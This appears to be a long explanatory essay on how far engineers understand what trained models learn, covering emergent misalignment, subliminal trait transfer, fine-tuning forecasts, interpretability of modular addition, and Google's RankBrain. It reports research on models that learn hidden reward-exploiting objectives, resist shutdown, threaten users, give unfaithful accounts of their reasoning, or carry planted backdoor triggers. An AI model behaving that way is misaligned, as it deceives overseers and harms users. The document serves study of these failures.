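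*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. Because a test set is finite, two equally good models will get slightly different scores by luck. The smaller BERT's error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar examples was only 0.21. For the larger BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the models. Engineers can therefore easily read too much into small differences between runs. Luck in the choice of test questions can't explain McCoy's result, though, because a range of 66 points is far too wide.

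### What scaling laws predict

Average error is much easier to predict than behaviour on a particular kind of input. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that gives the loss of a larger run. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

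N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. LinkedIn uses the same kind of error measure for click predictions. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but the predicted loss never falls below 1.69, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

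The formula predicts how much ten times the compute would lower the loss. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to a loss of about 1.94. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so an engineer with ten times as much compute can multiply each by 3.16. The loss then falls to about 1.86, and the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

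Scaling laws can predict a larger model's average loss before anyone has built it, and companies spend a great deal of money based on these predictions. But scaling laws don't show which tokens the larger model will predict better. The improvement could come from arithmetic, Welsh or the names of footballers.

Researchers have tried to extend these laws to performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that in 39% of cases a task score, suitably transformed, closely followed a straight line as the loss improved. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Some of the other 61% may still be predictable, because they may follow a different curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, says that a careful choice of measure removes some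 of the irregularity but not all of it. As models grow, performance jumps suddenly on some tasks and gets worse on others, sometimes recovering later.

The same review also describes a more encouraging result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that two models trained on the same data and with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture and training settings. An engineer who keeps her data fixed can therefore use the loss as a guide to what a model can do, but if she changes the data, models with the same loss may have different abilities. Understanding of the training process is therefore weakest for the part that matters most, the data, because nobody can hold a description of it in mind.

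### Insecure code and its side effects

Fine-tuning looks like an easier case, because the dataset may be small enough for one person to read, and she can compare the model before and after training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report such an experiment, which they first made public in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it.

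As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But some of its answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with code also changed. They called for AI to enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers and users would want. None of the original GPT-4o's answers were. The figure was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, and the effect almost vanished in weaker recent models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

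They then varied the training data to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. The replies in the two insecure datasets contained identical flaws, but only the dataset without those requests produced a model that praised Nazis. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the intent that the replies imply. A malicious assistant would write code with a hidden flaw, whereas an assistant that includes a flaw at the user's request is being helpful.

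Code wasn't essential either. The group asked a model to continue lists of numbers under an instruction to be evil, deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the lists, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, especially when the test questions resembled the training data in format. The group also tested a Qwen coding model every ten training steps. Training on secure and insecure code had similar effects on the measures of misalignment for about 40 steps. The effects then diverged while the model was still getting better at its coding task, so stopping the training early doesn't look like a remedy.

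Before publishing, the researchers asked people who didn't know the result to predict it. Owain Evans, who led the work, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the people in this "little survey" did not expect the finding, and that he isn't aware of any earlier theory that implied it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by a different group, describes the people surveyed as experts and their answers as showing that the effect was highly unexpected. A small informal survey about one experiment is weak evidence about how well researchers predict training in general, particularly because the experiment became famous for being surprising.

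Evans now offers an explanation, though he doesn't claim it is complete. During its original training, a language model learns from text by and about many sorts of people, and later training settles it into the role of a helpful assistant. Characters who are malicious in general are more common in that text than characters who are malicious about Python and kind about everything else, so becoming malicious in general is an easier way to fit the new data. He adds that weaker models may not recognize why it is bad to give someone code with a hidden flaw, which would explain why they change less. Training the same model on the same data several times also gives different amounts of misalignment, much as repeated training gave different results on McCoy's word-order test.

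The explanation came after the result, but it has been useful since. If the implied character is what matters, other kinds of bad advice should have the same effect, and they do. Betley and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. An engineer who has read these papers would now be suspicious of a dataset that would have seemed harmless to her in 2024. Her process understanding has improved through experiments on finished models rather than closer study of the training recipe.

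### Traits that pass through numbers

She could at least have seen the flaws in the code, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes training data with no apparent sign of what the model would learn. The researchers took a "teacher", a language model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The lists never mentioned owls, but the student came to prefer owls as well.

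The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, applies the method to misalignment. This time the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They removed every list that contained any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, including 666, 911 and 187 (the California penal code section for murder). Training a student on the remaining lists could still make it misaligned.

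A short calculation makes this less mysterious. Let f(x) be a model's output for an input x. Suppose that the student starts with weights w, and that the teacher is the same model after a small change, with weights w + d. On any input x, their outputs differ by approximately ∇f(x)·d. If the student now takes one training step towards the teacher's output, with half the squared difference as its objective, its weights change by

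η(∇f(x)·d)∇f(x)

The dot product of this change with d shows whether the student moves in the direction of the teacher. It equals η(∇f(x)·d)², which can't be negative because it is a square, so the step moves the student toward the teacher or, at worst, leaves it no further along. This is true for every x, whether it concerns owls or strings of digits. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version.

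The argument depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. Otherwise, d would not be small and the approximation would fail. That fits the experiments, in which traits passed between models of the same origin, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and student. But the calculation covers one small step with exact outputs, whereas a real student takes many steps on sampled text. It doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass or which traits will pass most easily. According to Nature Asia's summary of the journal paper, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

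Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular, cheaper way to fine-tune a model that freezes its weights and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights, and it is harder to tell whether LoRA explains the GPT results. If the claim is correct, a choice that most engineers make to save money would determine whether a model picks up a trait that appears nowhere in its data.

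An engineer can't rule out subliminal learning by reading the training data, however carefully. She would have to know which model wrote the data and what that model was like. If she knows this and has heard of subliminal learning, she has grounds for suspicion that the data alone would not give her.

### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Researchers can also start from a finished model and estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output, which is called training-data attribution. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much computation.

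Influence functions replace the second training run with an estimate. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is its prediction for everything, and is trained on the examples 1, 2 and 6. The weight that minimizes the average of ½(w − y)² over these examples is their mean, 3. The estimated effect of removing an example is the gradient of that example's own error, divided by the curvature of the average error (how fast its slope changes, here 1) and by the number of examples. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimated change is −1 and the new weight would be 2. The true new weight is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small because one example in three is a lot to remove, and with 3,000 examples the error would hardly matter.

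In a deep network, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues approximated it for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared a theme with the output rather than its wording. But a passage's influence nearly vanished when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases. This sensitivity to order is part of what the models had learned, and their engineers could not have inferred it from the training recipe.

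Attribution is of limited use for prediction because it starts from an output that somebody has already noticed and returns a list of examples that researchers still have to interpret. In the insecure-code experiment, the list might have included the 6,000 coding tasks, but it wouldn't have explained why training on them led the model to praise Nazis. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object in *Alignment Forecasting* that tracing failures to the data and then filtering it is slow and expensive, because developers must first create the faulty model.

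If training runs tended to produce the same internal mechanisms, what people learned about one model would help them predict the next. There is some evidence that they do. Researchers have repeatedly found curve-detecting units in image networks of different designs. The evidence from language models is more modest. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five copies of a small language model that differed only in their random seeds, and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies. This may understate the similarity, because two models could share mechanisms without having matching individual neurons.

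Fine-tuning sometimes has more consistent results than McCoy's experiment suggests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow dataset, hoping some runs would learn the task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They found none that clearly did. They also report that a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for an input) before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular test questions would be afterwards.

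### Forecasting a fine-tuning run

Two experiments from 2026 test prediction directly. For the first, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. One contains everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. They showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. The options included resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

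The 21 researchers who passed an attention check made 168 predictions and were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours and any of those counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence.

This is much better evidence than the survey about insecure code, but it measures something quite specific. The datasets came from a search for data with effects that are hard to foresee, so the score is probably lower than it would be for ordinary data. The researchers also spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and could not run any experiments. An engineer preparing a fine-tuning run has more time and can try it on a small model first. Such a trial is valuable because 72% of the full collection had the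 same effect on all five other models the group tried. The share was 53% among datasets that had fooled every automated judge, so a trial is less reliable for data whose effects are especially hard to predict. Some datasets also failed to reproduce their effect when the group trained on them again.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86% on the same 64 datasets, considerably better than the researchers. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which helped its score because 67% of the datasets cause that behaviour. But it also named the intended behaviour 57% of the time, nearly three times as often as the researchers did.

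Chen and colleagues set a harder problem, in which a forecaster receives a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery, and must estimate the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure clearly more common. They compiled more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, and checked the answers by training the models and giving them multiple-choice tests. They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final evaluation, so the forecaster had to extrapolate to new models and new datasets.

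The forecasters' main score was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no more accurate than chance on a balanced set of questions. The difference from its 86% in the other study probably comes from the questions. In that study, every dataset was certain to cause something on a short list, and the model only had to pick which. In this one, most of the correct answers were "no", and the forecaster had to judge whether an effect would be large enough to count.

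Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task between two language models and a simple statistical formula. The first model inspects the dataset and writes a report on any bad patterns in it. The second reads the report and rates how strongly the data push towards each type of failure. The formula then combines the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often that failure appeared in earlier training runs, and how often the model already shows it. This system scored 0.801 and got 69.7% of the balanced questions right. The formula relies mostly on the highest rating for any failure, so the best sign that a dataset will make a model deceptive is a strong push towards bad behaviour of some kind, which agrees with Evans's explanation of emergent misalignment.

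This is a fairly limited kind of process understanding. The forecast is a probability based on past cases, much as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing how any of them will start. About a third of the datasets contained failures that the researchers had written on purpose. Half came from two existing collections of fine-tuning data, and most of those datasets had failures mixed in, so an attentive reader could often find failures in the data. Every dataset in the benchmark was small, and the models were trained only to imitate example replies. When the researchers used the forecasts to filter training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

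*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes another way to predict what training on a dataset would do to a model. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method averages the model's activations on the data and adds that average to its activations as it answers test questions. Those answers are the prediction. Because the method requires access to activations, outsiders can't use it on a company's closed model, though the company could.

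All of these forecasters require someone to specify which behaviour to predict. Chen and colleagues suggest training one to warn that a dataset will cause some kind of misalignment, without specifying which, but they haven't yet tested this on failures the forecaster wasn't trained on. In 2024, an engineer about to fine-tune a model on insecure code could have asked a forecaster whether the model would write more insecure code, but she would have had little reason to ask whether the training would also change its opinion of the Nazis.

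## What it takes to understand a learned function

An engineer who could not predict what a training run would teach her model can still study the model afterwards. She might study its input-output mapping, which is the output it gives for every possible input, or its algorithm, which is the series of steps that leads from input to output. She might also ask what the intermediate numbers in those steps represent. For example, one number inside a feed ranker might be high whenever a post is about football. Or she might look for a tendency that shows up across many subjects, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter people whether they ask about poetry or tax. Researchers sometimes call such a tendency the model's objective, which is confusing because it need not match the objective that the engineers used in training.

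Knowing one of these doesn't guarantee knowing the others. Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One adds them in turn, and the other computes n(n + 1)/2. The programs agree in every test up to n = 40,000. But on a computer that can't store numbers above 2,147,483,647, the second program fails at n = 60,000, because n(n + 1) is about 3.6 billion before halving. The first program never stores anything larger than the answer, 1,800,030,000. Someone who knew the two algorithms could have predicted this without running either program.

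### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest.

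The researchers knew the training process completely. They also knew the correct answer to every question and could check the network on all of them. They didn't know what algorithm the network used, because the training process didn't specify how to add. For thousands of passes through the data, the network got its training questions right and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, it began to answer nearly all of the remaining questions correctly too.

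The researchers found that the trained network adds by rotating around a circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line. At frequency k, the network places the number a on the circle at k × a/113 of a full turn from the starting point. The main network in the study relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

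For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which becomes 17 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 sits at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°, the angle for 17. The wrap-around needs no extra step because a full turn returns a point to where it started.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

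The sum runs over the five frequencies. When c is correct, each angle is a whole number of turns, so each cosine is 1; otherwise each cosine is lower. The table gives the scores of three candidates for 50 + 80, with all frequencies weighted equally.

| Candidate | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

With frequency 14 alone, 25 scores almost as well as 17, because the eight steps from 17 to 25 make 112/113 of a full turn around the circle. The other frequencies give 25 a much lower score than 17.

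To test this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the formulas meant to describe them. Scores of the form above explained 95% of the variation in the network's own scores. When the researchers substituted them for the network's scores, the error on the test questions, already tiny, fell to about a fifth. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while deleting all frequencies other than those five made it smaller. Someone who knows the account can therefore predict which changes will break the network, as function understanding requires.

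*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, calls the algorithm "completely understandable". That is a fair description, but the account of the network still has gaps. Of its 512 neurons (the units that compute its intermediate numbers), 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and the other 79 did not.

### Rival accounts of the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that different training settings could produce a different algorithm for the same task. They called the rotation method the clock and the alternative the pizza. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. At frequency k, with the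 circle's radius as 1, that midpoint is

cos(πk(a − b)/113) × (cos(πk(a + b)/113), sin(πk(a + b)/113))

The bracket gives a direction that depends only on a + b, from which the network can compute the sum. The factor in front depends on a − b and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. At frequency 14, for example, 50 and 54 are almost exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint is only about 1% of the way from the centre to the edge. A pizza network can barely use that frequency to compute 50 + 54 and has to rely on the others, while a clock network doesn't have this problem.

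So a clock network and a pizza network can give the same answer to all 12,769 questions and still work differently. Someone who knew the mapping and assumed that every such network was a clock would be wrong about which questions are hardest for a pizza network. Zhong's group also found both methods inside one network.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods are versions of one more abstract method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose that a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The number must be 10. The problem can't be split exactly this way when the modulus is 113, which is prime, but the neurons do something similar. Each responds to a group of candidates that sit close together on the circle for its frequency, and a few such groups have only the right answer in common. In the table above, frequency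 14 leaves both 17 and 25 as candidates, and the other frequencies rule out 25. The researchers prove that, for neurons of this kind, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found that this description fits clocks, pizzas and simpler networks of one to four layers.

An earlier paper, *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for both modular addition and combining permutations (rearrangements of a list), but another group analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method. McCracken's group is more careful about what it has left open. It doesn't know why networks learn only a handful of frequencies when they have more than one layer or can adjust how they encode the inputs, or how many neurons each frequency needs. The group considers an answer to the second question necessary for fully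 understanding the task.

Modular multiplication shows that apparent complexity can come from the method of analysis. When researchers looked for frequencies in networks trained to multiply, the networks seemed to use all of them at once, so multiplication looked less interpretable than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to looking for the wrong kind of pattern. Every number from 1 to 6, for example, is a power of 3 modulo 7: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, you can add the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. (The ordinary product, 12, also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.) When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, they find that the network multiplies by adding exponents and that only a few frequencies matter.

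I think an account of a network can be called complete only if we say which questions it should answer. The clock predicts every answer of the network that Nanda's group studied, and the effect of deleting a frequency. It doesn't predict which frequencies a network will learn in the next training run, or whether it will learn a clock at all. The case was also unusually favourable, with one layer, a known mapping and few enough inputs to try them all, yet the analysis still took a lot of manual work.

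### Tracing one answer in a language model

Nobody can write down a language model's mapping in advance. Its neurons are also hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second network to imitate parts of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second network uses a very large number of "features", of which only a few are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning. For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how features raised or lowered others on the way to the answer. They then test the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

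For one of their prompts, 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate and the last digit are enough to identify 95. As in modular addition, the network combines several pieces of partial information.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately. Its explanation would convince most readers, but it fails the check for understanding a function, which is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes.

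The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take hours of work. The graphs also describe the stand-in network, which leaves out part of what the original does, including how the original selects which earlier words to use.

Researchers could once complain that they had nothing to read, but more recent tools produce more than anyone can get through. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* that the internal states a model can put into words form a shared workspace, a term from psychology for information that many mental processes can use at once. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that J-Lens, the tool from this research, generates more text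 about a model's inner workings than the model writes. Other methods find millions of features.

### Partial explanations and full ones

In 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should choose concrete problems and look for whatever understanding helps solve them. There is a good case for this. Lillicrap and Kording's argument from compactness doesn't rule out explaining one output or finding the cause of one unwanted behavior. Researchers can also easily tell whether they have succeeded by checking whether the problem has gone away.

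A partial explanation is much weaker support for a claim that a model will never do something. In modular addition, a researcher who has explained 95% of the variation in the scores can run all 12,769 questions and confirm that the other 5% never changes an answer. She can't test every input to a language model, and its response to some rare phrase could come entirely from the part she hasn't explained. To rule out such a response from the weights, she would need to explain everything that could affect the output.

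Some researchers therefore want models that people can fully understand. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains that in ordinary networks, most neurons connect to every neuron in the neighbouring layers, which spreads even simple concepts across many neurons. OpenAI built an experimental language model with far fewer connections to make it easier to understand. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, estimated that it was at best as capable as GPT-1, a model from 2018, though nobody had compared the two directly. For now, the models that come closest to being fully understood are too weak to sell. The models people use can only be partially explained, and partial explanations are better at accounting for known behaviour than at ruling out behaviour nobody has noticed yet.

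### An audit for a hidden objective

A model's general tendencies are difficult to study because researchers rarely know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) solved this by training a language model to have a hidden objective they had chosen, which was to get high scores from reward models regardless of what its users wanted. Reward models are programs that score answers, and they are often used to train chatbots. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models have odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to give answers that would exploit some of these biases. The model went on to exploit others that this later training had never rewarded.

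Each symptom looks trivial on its own. An auditor who found chocolate in a savoury recipe might record a minor fault in the model's cooking advice. But if she knew the model's objective and had a list of the preferences it believed in, she could predict its behaviour on other subjects.

Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three of them could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's intermediate numbers into features. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

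This is encouraging for anyone who has both the weights and the data, as a model's owner does. They can use a strange feature to work out what to search for in billions of words of training text, or a strange document to work out what to ask the model. But the failed team lacked both kinds of access, so its failure doesn't show which one mattered more. The setup also favoured people who could search the data, because the researchers had put the objective in it in plain English. If the model had learned its objective from lists of numbers, as Cloud's student model learned a preference for owls, a search of the data might have found nothing.

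### Writing a network without training it

By Lillicrap and Kording's standard, a description is useful if programmers could write a working network from it without training the network. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported something close to this in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, the rules and source code of a simple version of the video game Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Astra had no tools and couldn't try anything out. In a single reply, it wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game.

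Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the experiments. The table combines their averages with the original scores, which *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists in full. The trained game networks learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, over 500 million steps.

| Task | Astra, MIT | Astra, Turing Institute | Trained network |
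|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (points) | 517 | 457 | 25 |
| Seaquest (points) | 53 | 26 | 89 |
| Asterix (points) | 53 | 66 | 55 |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | not tested | 49.6% | 96.7% |

Astra's advantage over the trained networks in Breakout is less impressive than it looks, because those networks were probably poor. Goworek and colleagues cite a better-tuned PPO network that scored about 679, though possibly under different conditions. Their three attempts with Astra also varied widely, scoring 514, 550 and 307. But Astra's ability is real, since it did equally well on versions of the game with left and right swapped or the board upside down. Those versions exist nowhere else, so it can't have been copying a network it had seen.

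The written network was easy to understand. It has only 815 nonzero weights. Its first layer calculates where the ball will land, and its second moves the paddle there. Two language models, each given the weights and the game's rules, independently translated the network into ordinary Python programs. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tried. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks.

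Astra seems to have devised a rule for playing the game and then translated it into weights. Earlier models could already devise such a rule. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Kundu repeated the experiments with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and found that every network the model wrote from scratch for simple control tasks implemented a textbook method.

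Handwritten digits have no such rule. Astra wrote detectors for strokes and loops, and its networks recognized between 74% and 86% of the 0s and 1s but at most 23% of the 9s. A few lines of code that compare each image with the average image of each digit get 82.0% right overall. Astra therefore passes Lillicrap and Kording's test when a short rule is enough, but does badly on the kind of task they had in mind.

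Even on Breakout, being able to write a network doesn't mean being able to understand a trained one. Astra set about 4% of the weights, typically to values around 10, whereas PPO sets nearly all of them, with a typical size of 0.08.

The MIT group also reported repairing a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra, which could use code and run the model a limited number of times, traced the looping to a pattern inside the network. Removing that pattern raised the model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goworek and colleagues relay the objection that the edit stopped the looping without making the model better at maths. Kundu then got Claude to raise the score from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing only the output stage, partly by making the model's choice of words more random. Since two different repairs raised the score,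 a successful repair is weak evidence for any particular account of the fault.

### Reading weights

Takehi's group also gave Astra the weights of four trained networks and asked what the networks did. Astra named the correct game for all four. In the Turing Institute's repeat, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were right every time, but they did no better than chance once the researchers had shuffled the weights, which shows that they were using the weights to answer.

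They seem to have used mainly the first layer, though. In these networks, each weight in that layer belongs to a known square of the board and a known type of object, so a person can see where the paddle moves or where the maze is by plotting the weights' sizes. Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three more games, two of which they designed. In one, based on Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, it never noticed that an enemy ship was firing the hazards. It could describe a game's layout much better than its rules.

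Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern when Claude Opus 5.5 read image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Claude was good at arithmetic on particular parts. For example, it used the weights to work out how long one network had been trained. Certain running averages start at 1 and keep nine-tenths of their value at each training step. In this network they were near 0.9³ = 0.729, so Claude concluded that training had stopped after about three steps.

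Claude was much worse at saying what the networks recognized. One network had learned to sort photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. When Ahmed changed the order of its outputs, Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it gave them the names of the animals that usually occupy those positions. In another network, which classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Claude identified the output for trees as the one for frogs. Most of these tests ran only once, but they suggest that Claude read some real structure in the weights and filled in the meaning from memory.

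Size is another limit, and commercial language models have billions of weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which describes a language model writing weights that steered a real tractor, cites Liu and Yang's finding that Astra without tools could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse at 3,457.

### When an AI understands the model

If these abilities improve, a company might own a model that none of its staff can explain but that another AI can. Whether the company would understand its model depends partly on what counts as the company's knowledge. Companies already rely on knowledge that is spread among many employees. An AI's knowledge might also count as the company's if people can retrieve and use it.

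An engineer can read the Python translation of the Breakout network, see that it ignores the bricks, and predict what the network would do if the bricks were arranged differently. She understands the learned function, even though an AI extracted it.

Researchers at the Turing Institute deliberately poisoned a language model by training it to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra compared its weights with those of a clean model and picked out the poisoned one in all ten attempts. However, it never identified the keyword or the behaviour. It suggested some rare tokens as the likely trigger, but they were probably traces of the gibberish. When the researchers instead poisoned the model with a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in seven attempts out of ten, which is not clearly better than guessing. Such a tool would help a company detect some kinds of tampering,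 but its engineers would know no more about what the model does. Similarly, Duede and Davey's mathematician can trust a checked proof without knowing how the network found it.

The difficult case is an AI that could correctly answer every question about a model but whose reasons were too long for anyone to follow. Its owner could get an answer to any question she thought to ask, but she still wouldn't understand the model, because she couldn't anticipate its behaviour herself. She would be relying on the AI's understanding, and the AI would itself be a learned function.

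She would also need to know when to believe the AI. Claude reported 70% confidence when it mistook the satellite images for animal photographs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another language model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight networks whose weights had been shuffled, with a median confidence of 80%. An engineer can test a claim like "this network ignores the bricks" by moving the bricks, but if the AI tells her that a model has no hidden trigger, she has no particular input to try.

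## What the owners of learned systems know in practice

In March 2016, Paul Haahr, a senior engineer on Google's search ranking, spoke at SMX West, a search marketing conference, on subjects including RankBrain, a machine-learning system that had helped Google interpret search queries since early 2015. One listener tweeted, "Google understands how RankBrain works but not really what it is doing." Another tweeted only the second half of that statement. The reporter from Search Engine Roundtable (2016), who was also there, wrote that Haahr was joking to some extent.

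The first tweet's version of the remark separates process understanding from function understanding neatly, perhaps more neatly than Haahr did. His own words from the following year are less striking but more reliable. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves* (2017) reports that he recommended a newspaper article about whether AI can learn to explain itself and added that these problems "are coming up at work every day".

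In a Twitter reply, Google's John Mueller denied a similar claim, that the company's engineers do not "know the exact composition of their highly complex algorithm". Search Engine Roundtable reported his denial alongside a statement by the journalist Danny Sullivan that Google's engineers had told him they didn't really understand how RankBrain worked. Search Engine Roundtable's reporter guessed that no single engineer knows everything about the ranking, but that most can work out why Google handled a query in an unexpected way.

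### How Google kept its ranking readable

The US government's antitrust case against Google later produced much better evidence than tweets. Google certainly knew how it had trained RankBrain. According to trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), it fine-tuned both RankBrain and a later system, DeepRank, on ratings of search results. Pandu Nayak, a senior search-quality executive, testified that Google had for years kept AI out of its ranking because it believed people should build and understand the system. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that this changed in 2015, but that Nayak still considered it risky to hand the whole ranking over to deep learning.

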